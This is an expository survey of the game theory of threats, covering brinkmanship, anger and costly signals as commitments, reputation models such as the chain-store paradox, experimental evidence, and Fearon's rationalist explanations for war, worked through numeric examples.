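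Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It reduces the threatener's expected loss if the threat fails, but the threatener still has to bind itself, because after a refusal it would rather switch the device off and get 0 than run a risk with an average loss of 4. The risk therefore has to be at least partly outside its control.

Schelling was mainly concerned with two nuclear powers that could destroy each other. Neither could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but each could do things that made an accidental war more likely. Slantchev compares this to two non-swimmers in a boat. Neither would deliberately capsize it, but one can rock it, and then an unexpected wave may capsize it.

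During the Berlin Airlift of 1948 and 1949, Soviet fighters flew dangerously close to Western transport planes. Shooting the transports down would have been too provocative, but flying near them created a risk of collision. A British plane crashed after one of these encounters, killing everyone on board, and the Soviet plane crashed too. The British then sent escorts with orders to shoot at anything that threatened the transports, and the Soviet pilots stopped. If they had continued, they would probably have lost a plane, and the Soviet Union would have had to decide whether to retaliate.

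A threatener doesn't need to know how much risk it is creating. Slantchev argues that Kennedy put more pressure on Khrushchev in 1962 than he realized, because Khrushchev knew about the nuclear weapons in Cuba and feared that he would lose control of them. Slantchev thinks Kennedy would not have been willing to run so high a risk if he had known.

Threateners can also raise the risk in steps. In Powell's models of brinkmanship, two states take turns, and a state that doesn't want to give in can raise the risk of disaster a little further. Neither knows how much risk the other will accept. The standard example can be adapted to show what each side has to consider. Suppose that one more round of resistance brings execution with probability r. If nothing happens, the threatener gives up with probability g, and otherwise the target complies. The target should hold out for that round if

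```
-100r - 40(1 - r)(1 - g)  >  -40
```

With r at 0.1, the target should hold out if it thinks the threatener will give up with a probability above about 0.17. With r at 0.3, that threshold is about 0.64. A threatener that plans to give up after one more round should stay in if the target will yield with a probability above about 0.03 when r is 0.1, or 0.11 when r is 0.3. The threatener can be more persistent because execution would harm it much less than the target.

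Powell showed that the state willing to accept the greater risk does not always win such a contest. Each state acts on what it believes about the other, so a determined state may give up first because it thinks its opponent is even more determined.

Slantchev finds that threateners don't leave execution to chance when some of them would be willing to execute anyway. In his model, a threatener chooses the probability that its threat will automatically start a war if the target resists, without knowing how much the target would accept. A threatener that intends to fight has no reason to choose less than certainty, because it would fight in any case and a greater risk makes the target more likely to yield. Choosing a smaller risk would therefore reveal reluctance to fight, so some reluctant threateners choose certainty too. The 0.4 device makes most sense when the target already knows that the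 threatener doesn't want to execute.

Another objection is that, as Slantchev notes, leaders in real crises often try to reduce the shared risk of disaster instead of increasing it. Fearon and Schultz find it unsatisfying to treat the start of a war as an accident that leaders can't control. The theory explains how a threat could work when nobody would choose to carry it out, but it also needs to explain why the people involved couldn't stop.

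### Anger as a commitment

People sometimes carry out threats because they are angry, even when doing so harms them. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that this anger can be useful to the threatener, because others have a reason not to provoke someone they know will want revenge whatever the consequences. Anger changes the threatener's payoffs when the target refuses. The target can judge a person's anger from their face, voice and past behaviour, though some people can fake anger and others calm down.

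Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, add an explanation of how making a threat could itself produce the anger needed to carry it out. In their theory, frustration is the difference between the payoff a person expected and the best one still available, if the expected payoff was higher. A frustrated person puts a negative weight on the other person's money:

```
utility = own money - θ × frustration × other's money
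```

Here θ measures how prone the person is to anger. In one of the games, the target can share or grab. If the target shares, the threatener gets $13 and the target gets $7. If the target grabs, the threatener can accept $3 and leave the target with $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

Suppose the threatener expected the target to share. It expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so its frustration is 10. Accepting gives it a utility of 3 - 170θ and punishing gives it 0, so it punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. A threatener who had expected the target to grab isn't frustrated and takes the $3, however prone to anger it is.

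Issuing a threat can therefore make it credible. The threatener says it will punish grabbing, and both sides come to expect the target to share. If the target grabs after all, the threatener is disappointed and wants to punish. But this works only if the threatener expects the threat to succeed, because otherwise it won't be angry when the target grabs.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 participants in 16 sessions at Virginia Tech. Each participant played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions, the players who could punish could also send their partners a message of up to 140 characters. The payoffs varied from round to round, so punishing cost between $1 and $5. In some rounds the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond, and any message came after the first grab. Participants also reported what they planned to do and what they expected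 from their partners.

Messages led the first players to share more often, in 58% of games with messages compared with 41% without. A little over half of the messages were threats. The table gives the results for the sessions with messages, counting first players as sharing only if they did so after the message.

| | First player shared | Second player punished after grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| **Short game, threat** | 66% | 43% |
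| **Short game, other message** | 46% | 18% |
| **Long game, threat** | 55% | 43% |
| **Long game, other message** | 34% | 23% |

Altogether, first players defied 276 threats, and second players carried out 119 of them, or 43%. That is far more than would be expected if players were purely selfish, but more than half of the defied threats were still bluffs. A first player who cared only about average earnings should have given in only if the chance of punishment was at least 53%, or 67% in the games where punishing was most expensive. The overall rate was lower, which suggests that defying a threat often paid, although the first players who gave in may have faced more convincing threats.

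It is harder to say whether threatening made people more willing to punish. Dufwenberg and colleagues decided which sessions would have messages, but the players chose whether to send threats. People who said in a survey that they were more willing to punish unfair treatment also sent more threats, so those who threatened might have punished more often anyway. Overall, second players punished 30% of grabs both with and without messages. Messages did increase second players' stated plans to punish, which they reported in every game, whether or not anyone grabbed.

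The reported beliefs give the theory better support. Second players who had expected their partners to share were more likely to punish grabbing, even after controlling for whether they had sent a threat. Selfishness or a concern for fairness would not explain this pattern, because the expectation no longer affects anyone's payoff once the partner has grabbed. But expectations were not assigned at random either, so the link between expectations and punishment is still a correlation.

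Earlier experiments had mixed results. An earlier draft, *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), describes work by Croson and colleagues (2003) in which people who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were more likely to reject low ones. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), by contrast, people carried out only one of the five threats they had a chance to carry out. Five cases are too few to settle much, but they are a reason not to assume people always feel bound by their threats.

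### Signals of resolve

Some threateners are already willing to carry out a threat and only need to convince the target. Saying so is not enough, because a bluffer would say the same. They can spend money on something visible, such as a military exercise. Theorists call this burning money or sinking costs. The spending doesn't bind the threatener, since the money is gone whether it executes or backs down. It convinces the target only if a bluffer would not be willing to spend as much.

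In the standard example, a bluffer who could fool the target would gain 40, and so would pay up to 40 to do it. A convincing signal therefore has to cost 40. A genuine threatener that values the concession at 70 can pay this and keep 30, but one that values it at 40 has nothing left. Slantchev suggests that American nuclear missiles in Western Europe may have been such a signal, because they were expensive and would have made little difference to the outcome of an all-out nuclear war. He admits that pure examples are hard to find.

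Sawada and colleagues propose a method that lets the defender spend less. In their model, the defender doesn't yet know how much it will care about some future dispute. Normally it finds out before choosing its signal, so a resolved defender has to spend enough to discourage an unresolved one from copying it. In one of their examples, an unresolved defender values the disputed object at 0.8, and two fifths of challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. A successful bluff is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, so a resolved defender has to spend 0.32 on its signal.

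If the defender commits in advance to a rule for which signal to send in each case, an unresolved defender can no longer copy a resolved one. The two signals then only have to look different, so the smallest available expenditure, 0.1 in the example, is enough. A defender that is likely to be resolved can save even more by spending the money only when it is unresolved, which makes spending a sign of weakness. With a 0.8 chance of being resolved, this reduces the average cost from 0.08 to 0.02.

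The defender loses less by signalling if it commits to such a rule, but war is just as likely as with ordinary burned money. The defender would still do better with audience costs if it could make them large enough. If it can't, the signalling rule gives it a higher average payoff and a lower probability of war than audience costs would.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that governments could commit to these rules through laws or automated systems, and mention the American DEFCON alert levels as a partial model. But DEFCON links military preparations to the level of danger, and a government's willingness to fight is much harder to write into a law. The rules also have their own commitment problem, because a government that discovers it is unresolved would like to break them and send the signal a resolved government would send. Sawada and colleagues assume that it can't, and leave imperfect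 commitment to future research. Their proposal could still be useful, because a government may find it easier to bind itself to hold a military exercise than to fight a war.

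## Executing a threat in order to be believed later

A threatener that hasn't bound itself may still have a reason to carry out a failed threat if later targets are watching. In the standard example, harming a target that refuses leaves the threatener 10 worse off, but it gains 40 if the harm persuades the next target to comply.

Economists study this mainly as predatory pricing, in which an established firm sells at a loss to punish a new competitor. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1981), Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies that found many cases in ocean shipping, where established lines used "fighting ships" against newcomers. They add that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to frighten off anyone else.

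### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974) asked in *The Chain Store Paradox* whether this reasoning works when everyone knows how many targets there are. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. Once a competitor has entered, the chain earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, but a competitor that expected a fight would stay out.

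Suppose the threatener in the standard example makes the same threat to 20 targets in turn. If the last target refused, the threatener would back down, because there would be no later target to influence. The last target expects this and refuses. Harming the nineteenth target would cost the threatener 10 and could not change what the last target does, so the threatener would back down there too. The nineteenth target can work this out and also refuses. The same argument applies to each earlier target, so every target refuses, and the threatener never carries out the threat and gets 0.

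Milgrom and Roberts point out that even if the threatener had harmed every target so far, the next target would still expect it to back down.

Selten thought a sensible chain store would fight in the early towns and that competitors would then stay out. He concluded that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal proposed treating the chain store's problem as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, in which the store assigns its own probabilities to how later competitors will respond. In the standard example, a threatener that reasoned this way would carry out its threat if it saw more than a one in four chance of persuading just the next target. But the proposal doesn't explain where these probabilities come from.

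### Imitating a tough threatener

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players fully rational but changed what the targets know. In their model, the targets believe there is a small probability that the threatener is tough, meaning that it would rather execute a threat than back down. In Schelling's terms, a tough threatener is giving a warning. An ordinary threatener has the payoffs of the standard example. The threatener knows whether it is tough or ordinary, but the targets can only judge by what it has done so far.

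If an ordinary threatener backs down, it shows that it is not tough, and every later target then refuses, as in Selten's argument. If it carries out the threat, later targets may think it is tough. To see how well this works, we start again from the last target and let p be the probability it assigns to the threatener being tough.

1. With one target left, only a tough threatener would execute. The target complies if p is at least 0.4, its critical risk.
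2. With two left, an ordinary threatener wants to bring the last target's belief up to 0.4. If p is lower than that, it can't do this by always executing, because the last target would then learn nothing from an execution. It therefore executes only some of the time, just often enough that an execution raises the belief to exactly 0.4.
3. By Bayes' rule, the belief after an execution is p divided by the total probability of execution, counting both types. For the result to be 0.4, that total must be p/0.4.
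4. The second-last target complies if the total is at least 0.4, so it needs p to be at least 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

Each additional target multiplies the belief needed for compliance by 0.4, so with k targets left it is 0.4 to the power k. A belief of 1% is enough while at least six targets remain, and a belief of one in a million is enough while at least 16 remain.

The next table starts from a belief of 1%. It shows the case in which every target from the fifth-last on refuses and the threatener carries out the threat each time.

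| Targets left | Belief needed for compliance | Target's belief | Probability that an ordinary threatener executes after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0016 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0041 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.0102 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With 20 targets, the first 15 comply, and the threatener collects 600 without harming anyone. With five targets left, a belief of 1% is slightly too low to make the next target comply, so it refuses. If the threatener backs down, it collects nothing from the remaining targets. If it carries out the threat, the next target's belief rises to exactly the level at which that target is indifferent between complying and refusing. In equilibrium, that target complies one time in four, which is worth 10 to the threatener on average, just enough to cover the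 cost of carrying out the threat.

Harm is therefore quite likely even though everyone behaves rationally. The fifth-last target always refuses, and the threatener executes with a total probability of 0.39. All the harm falls on the last five targets.

Kreps and Wilson show that this is essentially the only reasonable equilibrium, as long as fighting never makes the targets think the threatener is less tough. The threatener also has to care enough about the future. An ordinary threatener would back down at the first refusal if it valued a gain from the next target at less than a fifth of the same gain now.

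Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results by assuming that the entrants have a different doubt. In the entrants' model, the established firm always loses by fighting, but the entrants aren't sure that the model is right. They think there is a small chance that the firm fights every entrant automatically, and possibly also a small chance that it never fights. The entrants also have different alternatives to entering, so some are easier to deter than others. In one example, even the entrant who is hardest to deter has a fairly good alternative. If the entrants there initially see a one in a thousand chance that the firm fights automatically, a firm that does fight every time will face at most four entries. With a chance of one in a billion, the limit is 14. Neither limit depends on how many possible entrants there are.

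The targets don't need to have this doubt themselves. In another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, a firm faces two possible entrants, and all three know that the firm would lose by fighting. But the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the second entrant doesn't know this. The firm loses 0.2 by fighting the first entrant and gains 1 if this keeps out an uninformed second entrant, so it gains 0.3 on average by fighting. The first entrant therefore stays out, although it knows the firm is not tough. Selten's argument holds only if everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

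### Adjusting the demand

A threatener with a weak reputation can also ask for less. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, extended Kreps and Wilson's model to let the threatener choose its demand each time, and found that a reputation then benefits the threatener with as few as two targets.

In the standard example, where the demand is fixed at 40, a threatener facing two targets gets nothing if they think there is only a 1% chance that it is tough. Suppose instead that it can name its price and that no target refuses on principle. It can ask the last target for 1, because that target sees a 1% chance of a harm of 100. It can ask the second-last target for 10. If that target refused, an ordinary threatener would execute the threat just often enough to raise the last target's belief that it is tough to 10%, and so raise the last payment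 to 10, which is what execution costs. The total probability of execution is then also 10%, so the second-last target expects a harm of 10. With three or more targets left, the threatener would always execute, so it can ask for the full 100.

The general model includes targets that refuse every demand. The threatener can't persuade them, but it harms them anyway so that the others keep paying. As a result, some targets are harmed long before the last few rounds.

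Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to a legal dispute about judges who take bribes. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that defendants who hadn't paid such a judge should get new trials, because the judge had a reason to sentence them harshly as an example to others. Judge Richard Posner doubted that bribe-taking judges had given non-payers worse sentences than they deserved. Dal Bó and colleagues say their model settles the question in Ayres's favour. The model does show that a corrupt judge would have this incentive, even with a short career ahead and little reputation for toughness, but sentencing records are needed to tell whether a particular judge acted on it. Ayres noted that Maloney, a judge found to have extorted defendants, had sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County, though this could have other explanations, such as the cases he heard.

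### How much depends on the tough type

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged a weakness in their approach. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) proved a version of this suspicion. They showed that in a long enough game, a suitable small probability of an unusual type can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Targets comply when there is a small chance that the threatener is a type that always carries out its threats, but a small chance of some other unusual type could produce a different outcome.

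Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) studied a patient player who faces an endless series of short-term opponents, who are unsure which of many types the player is. If they give some positive probability to the type that always takes the action the player would most like to commit to, the player can guarantee itself nearly as much as it would get by committing.

In the standard example, a target refuses only if it thinks the total probability of execution is at most 0.4. If the threatener then executes, the probability that targets assign to the always-executing type rises by a factor of at least 2.5. If that probability starts at 1%, five refusals, each followed by execution, would raise it to about 98%, so there can't be a sixth refusal. This is true in every equilibrium, whatever other types the targets consider possible.

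At worst, then, a threatener that always executes loses 10 in each of the first five rounds and gains 40 in every round after that. The value of these payoffs to the threatener depends on its discount factor, which is the value it puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is guaranteed an average of about 37.5 per round, but with 0.9 it is guaranteed only 19.5, because the losses come first.

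The argument assumes that each target cares only about its own round. A target that will meet the threatener again might refuse even when it expects harm, to find out what the threatener will do or to build its own reputation. Klaus Schmidt (1993) showed that the guarantee still holds in games of conflicting interests if the threatener is patient enough compared with the target. In these games, the commitment that is best for one player also limits the other to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. The standard example is such a game. Against a threatener that always executes, the target can do no better than comply and get -40. Refusing can benefit the target only if it expects the threatener to give in before too long, so every execution is again evidence against that expectation. Relative patience matters because a very patient target could be willing to wait much longer for the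 threatener to give in.

Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) found that such reputations don't last if others observe the player's actions with noise. Suppose later targets hear whether the threatener carried out its threat, but one report in ten is wrong. They are 99% sure that it always carries out its threats, and they think any other type of threatener would back down. After one report that it backed down, they are still about 92% sure, because the report may be mistaken. An ordinary threatener can therefore back down now and then, saving itself 10 each time, at little risk. But after three such reports, the targets are only 12% sure. In the long run, they almost certainly learn that the threatener is ordinary.

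This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's result, since a patient player may collect most of its gains before its reputation fades. A blackmailer whose victims keep quiet has a more immediate problem, because later victims never hear that earlier threats were carried out. Noise can also undermine an ordinary commitment. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even a slight error in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

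### Threats without a last round

Selten's argument also fails if there is no last target, even if nobody suspects that the threatener is tough. Milgrom and Roberts describe an equilibrium in which a firm faces an endless series of potential entrants who know its payoffs exactly. They stay out as long as the firm has fought every entry so far, and they all enter once it has failed to fight. In the standard example, the threatener is willing to execute the threat if its discount factor is at least 0.2, because executing costs 10 but backing down would lose it 40 from every later target.

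But many other patterns are equilibria too. If all targets expect the threatener to back down regardless of what it has done before, it has no reason to carry out its threat, and their expectation is correct. Milgrom and Roberts found infinitely many equilibria between these extremes, including some in which the firm defends only certain markets. They concluded that the endless version predicts almost nothing, which is one reason they preferred a finite game with a small doubt.

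Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper also gives a general method for making punishments credible in endlessly repeated games. Anyone who deviates from the agreed pattern is punished for a fixed number of rounds. Players who do their part in the punishment do better in later rounds than they would have by shirking, and players who shirk are punished next. If players are patient enough, this method can sustain almost any average payoffs above what each player can secure against the others.

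If the same threatener and target repeat the standard example forever, the reward for executing the threat could be that the target resumes its payments. In this arrangement, the target pays 40 each round. If it ever refuses, the threatener must execute the threat. Payments start again if the threatener does so and stop for good if it doesn't. The same reasoning can also support a pattern in which the target pays every second round, or never pays. This explains how an established practice of extortion could survive, but not how it would begin.

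These equilibria require a threat that the threatener can use again. A blackmailer who publishes the photographs has nothing left to threaten that victim with. Shavell and Spier studied threats that can be carried out only once and found that the threatener gains nothing from making one if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, note that this holds even if the relationship could go on forever.

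The prospect of further payments can still keep the blackmailer who could sell the photographs for 10 from selling them, but Shavell and Spier find that this is true only if there is no known last round. If there is one, the victim pays nothing and he sells at once. Suppose there is none, the victim pays once a year, and both have a yearly discount factor of 0.9. A blackmailer who has just been paid can take 10 from the newspaper now or wait for payments that resume in a year, so he needs at least 1.1 a year to wait. The victim, who would lose 100 if he sold, is willing to pay up to 10 a year.

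Schwarz and Sonin show that a threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out can also extract regular payments, if he can divide it into small parts or take visible steps that each carry a small risk of disaster. A blackmailer might post a hint that has a 1% chance of exposing the victim. If the hint does not expose the victim, the threat remains, and the prospect of further payments gives the blackmailer a reason to take the risk. This works only if the supply of threats does not run out. With a fixed number of photographs to release one by one, he would have no reason to release the last, therefore none to release the one before it, and so on back to the first, as in the chain-store case.

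Schwarz and Sonin use this to explain why the United States got so little political advantage from its early monopoly on nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal, unlike a large conventional army, can't do harm in small amounts. The explanation fits their model, but they offer it as an illustration and don't test it against other explanations.

### What players do in experiments

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's model in an experiment with promises instead of threats. A borrower faced a series of lenders over eight rounds. There was a one-in-three chance that the borrower's payoffs made repaying the better choice in every round. Otherwise, the borrower earned more in any single round by keeping the money. The lenders couldn't tell which type of borrower they faced. As the model predicts, borrowers with a reason to default mostly repaid in the early rounds and defaulted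 more often towards the end. But the lenders trusted them somewhat more than the stated odds justified. The model fitted the results better if lenders were assumed to see an additional chance, of about 17%, that a borrower with a reason to default would repay anyway. Experimenters call this belief a homemade prior because the players bring it with them to the experiment.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game. One monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. In any single period, a weak monopolist earned more by giving way to an entrant, and a strong one earned more by fighting. Only some of the experiments included strong monopolists.

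Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, whether or not the researchers had included strong ones. This counts against Selten's backward induction as a description of behaviour, since it predicts no fighting when every monopolist is weak. Homemade priors could explain the fighting. Some people punish even when it leaves them worse off, as the second players did after 30% of grabs in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, so entrants have good reason to suspect that a monopolist might do the same. In the standard example, a 30% belief that the monopolist is such a person would be enough to make every target except the last comply.

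But Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions and found important departures from more general equilibrium models of the same kind. The early fighting therefore supports the general idea of reputation much better than it supports the exact calculations in the table above.

Simple learning could produce some of the same behaviour. Entrants who expect the monopolist to repeat its past behaviour would stay out after seeing it fight others, without considering whether it was strong. A monopolist who understood this would still have a reason to fight early. Juin-Kuan Chong, Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho (2006) compared the explanations using 28 sessions of lending and entry games. Their model, in which short-term players learn from experience and some long-term players deliberately teach them, fitted the data much better than the standard equilibrium models.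 They estimated that most long-term players were sophisticated enough to teach.

The evidence thus suggests that threateners build reputations deliberately and that their targets learn more simply than Kreps and Wilson assumed. It is less clear how much this tells us about real firms. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that the very few choices available in Jung and colleagues' experiment severely limit what it shows about actual markets. Monopolists in the experiment could only fight or give way, while a real firm can cut its prices by any amount, and its competitors may not be able to tell a punitive cut from an ordinary sale.

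## Why threats are carried out although both sides lose

Reputation can make a threat worth carrying out, but it doesn't explain why the two sides failed to settle first. In the standard example, they lose 110 in total if the threat is carried out. Any payment below 100, including no payment at all, would leave both better off. If both had foreseen the harm, they should have been able to agree on a way to avoid it.

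Strikes raise the same question. If a union and an employer could predict the terms that would end a strike, they could agree to those terms at the start and avoid the lost wages and profits. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this old paradox with the puzzle of why states fight wars.

### The range of possible settlements

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. The possible settlements cover a range of $40, which is the two sides' costs of fighting added together. In general, if the whole prize is worth 1, both sides prefer peace when

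```
p - a  <  A's share  <  p + b

p = probability that A wins a war
a = A's cost of fighting
b = B's cost of fighting
```

Since both sides always lose something by fighting, there is always a range of settlements that both prefer to a fight. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. They may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Many other explanations of war don't account for this failure. One is that no world government stops states from fighting. Another is that both sides expect to gain more from war than they lose, but they would gain even more from the same result without the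 fighting.

Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, a position only one candidate could hold at a time. But states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. When they can't, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics. Indivisibility seems even less important for blackmail, where the demand is often for money.

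### When the threatener doesn't know the harm

Suppose a threatener has bound itself to carry out its threat if the target refuses, and would lose 10 by doing so. It knows only that the harm to the target would be between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely. The target knows the exact harm and pays if the demand is no higher than that.

Let d be the demand. If the threatener raises it by 1, it has a (200 - d)/200 chance of collecting 1 more. It also has a 1/200 chance of losing a target who would have paid, which costs it the payment d and the 10 for execution. The best demand balances the two:

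```
200 - d  =  d + 10,   so   d = 95
```

Every target with less than 95 at stake refuses, so the threatener carries out its threat 47.5% of the time. Its average payoff is still about 45. Demanding only 40 would reduce the chance of execution to 20%, but would also lower the average payoff to 30. Given what it knows, the threatener therefore chooses sensibly even though it carries out nearly half of its threats. This example makes precise the trade-off Sechser describes, in which larger demands bring a greater risk of war.

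The example is a special case of a model in Fearon's appendix, in which one state seizes territory and the other, whose cost of fighting is known only to itself, decides whether to resist. He proves that there is always some risk of war if the first state's cost of fighting is low enough. The table shows the effect of that cost in the example.

| Threatener's cost of execution | Best demand | Probability of execution | Threatener's average payoff |
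|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 47.5% | 45.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

For private information to lead to execution, the uncertainty also has to be large. If the threatener knows that the harm lies between 90 and 110, its best demand is 90, and every target pays. With an average harm of 100 and a cost of 10, the threatener starts to risk refusals only if the harm could be more than about 37 above or below the average.

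The political scientist Erik Gartzke makes a related criticism in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that any sufficient explanation has to leave the outbreak of a particular war partly to chance. Similarly, the threat in the example has a 47.5% chance of being carried out, but an outsider who knows no more than the threatener can't predict which targets will refuse.

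### Why the target can't just say so

The threatener can't rely on a target's claim that it would lose only 60, because a target who would lose 150 would say the same thing to get a lower demand. Fearon shows that in his model, statements that have no direct effect on either side's payoffs don't change the demand or the risk of war, as long as the demanding state doesn't choose its demand at random. If some statement did lead to a lower demand, every target would make it, and the threatener would learn nothing from it.

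The economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers similarly argue that a country imposing economic sanctions and its target both have an incentive to understate how much the sanctions would hurt them.

Even a target who could prove how much is at stake might not bother, because no target in the example is worse off for the threatener's ignorance. If a target proves that 60 is at stake, the threatener will demand 60, so the target loses 60 whether it proves this and pays or stays silent and refuses. A target with 150 at stake gains 55 by staying silent, because it pays only 95. To get proof, the threatener would have to promise a discount, such as demanding only 50 from a target who proves that 60 is at stake. The threatener would gain by making this promise in advance, but would prefer to break it after seeing the proof.

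The threatener must also avoid lowering its demand after a refusal. It can infer from a refusal that the harm is below 95, and its best demand would then be 42.5. But if targets expected a second, lower demand, even those with much more than 95 at stake would refuse the first one. The high rate at which threats are carried out in the example therefore depends on the threatener being committed to its first demand as well as to doing the harm.

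Fearon finds incentives to misrepresent in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such statements, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have realized until 29 July that it needed to give a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

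Costly signals are more convincing than such statements. But a signal that only a determined state would send may have to be dangerous, so trying to correct a misunderstanding can itself raise the risk of war.

A disagreement about strength can also leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. If both states in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values war at $80 and will accept nothing less. Rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so on Fearon's account this disagreement must also come from private information. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own largely untested army. It couldn't convince Russia of its strength by boasting, and revealing its plans would have made them less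 likely to work.

Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that private information about military strength is often decisive. If it were, leaders who faced a firm opponent should conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had reasoned this way, although they often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that mistakes in reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than private information does.

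### Agreements that would not hold

Two states may know everything relevant about each other and still be unable to settle, because one of them would later break the agreement. Fearon's main example is a declining state that starts a war against a rising one.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide an income of 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1,000. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year with probability only 0.3. The winner takes the whole stream, and fighting costs the declining state 100 whether it wins or loses. War today is therefore worth 700 - 100 = 600 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will offer only what war would then be worth to the declining state, which is 300 - 100 = 200. Even if the declining state receives the whole income this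 year, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280, so it attacks now.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 61 a year forever to a war. The deal would be worth 610 to the declining state, compared with 600 from war, and 390 to the rising state, compared with at most 300. But next year the rising state could demand more, and the declining state would have to accept. In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the terms of a later peace, not because it fears a later attack.

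A concession can shift power in the same way. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Blackmail victims have a similar reason not to pay. Suppose the blackmailer in the standard example will come back twice, asking for 40 each time. Paying all three demands would cost the victim 120, so it is better to refuse the first and lose 100. Both would prefer a single payment of 40, but the blackmailer can't promise to stop. Unlike the declining state in Fearon's case, which has no safe way to do nothing, a blackmailer who foresees the refusal can keep quiet and get 0. In extortion, then, being unable to promise restraint should usually prevent the threat. It leads to harm only if the threatener misjudges the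 victim or is already bound.

Fearon also considers cases where each side would gain so much by attacking first that neither can trust the other to keep the peace. He compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because the states usually lived at peace with the same weapons before the war. But a large advantage from striking first shrinks the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes the other problems worse.

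### Incompatible commitments

Two sides may also commit themselves to demands that can't both be met. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated commitment as the central bargaining tactic. A union that wants $2 an hour, for example, can persuade its members that only incompetent negotiators would accept less. The negotiators would then lose their positions if they settled for $1.60, and the employer knows it. But the employer may have made a similar commitment to its shareholders.

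Suppose two bargainers must divide 100, and each commits itself to demanding either 60 or 40 without knowing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally, but if both demand 60, they get nothing.

| | Second demands 60 | Second demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **First demands 60** | (0, 0) | (60, 40) |
| **First demands 40** | (40, 60) | (50, 50) |

The game has two equilibria in which one bargainer demands 60 and the other 40, but nothing in the game determines who gets the larger share. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the other side demands 60 with probability q, demanding 60 gives an average of 60(1 - q) and demanding 40 gives 40q + 50(1 - q). These are equal when q is 0.2, so each side demands 60 one time in five. Both demand 60, and get nothing, 4% of the time. Each averages 48, compared with the 50 they would each get if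 both demanded 40.

If each side also loses 50 in a clash, the probability that each demands 60 falls to 0.1, and they clash only 1% of the time. The larger loss leaves both slightly better off, with an average of 49 each, because it makes them demand 60 less often. They benefit only if they know about the loss and adjust their demands to it.

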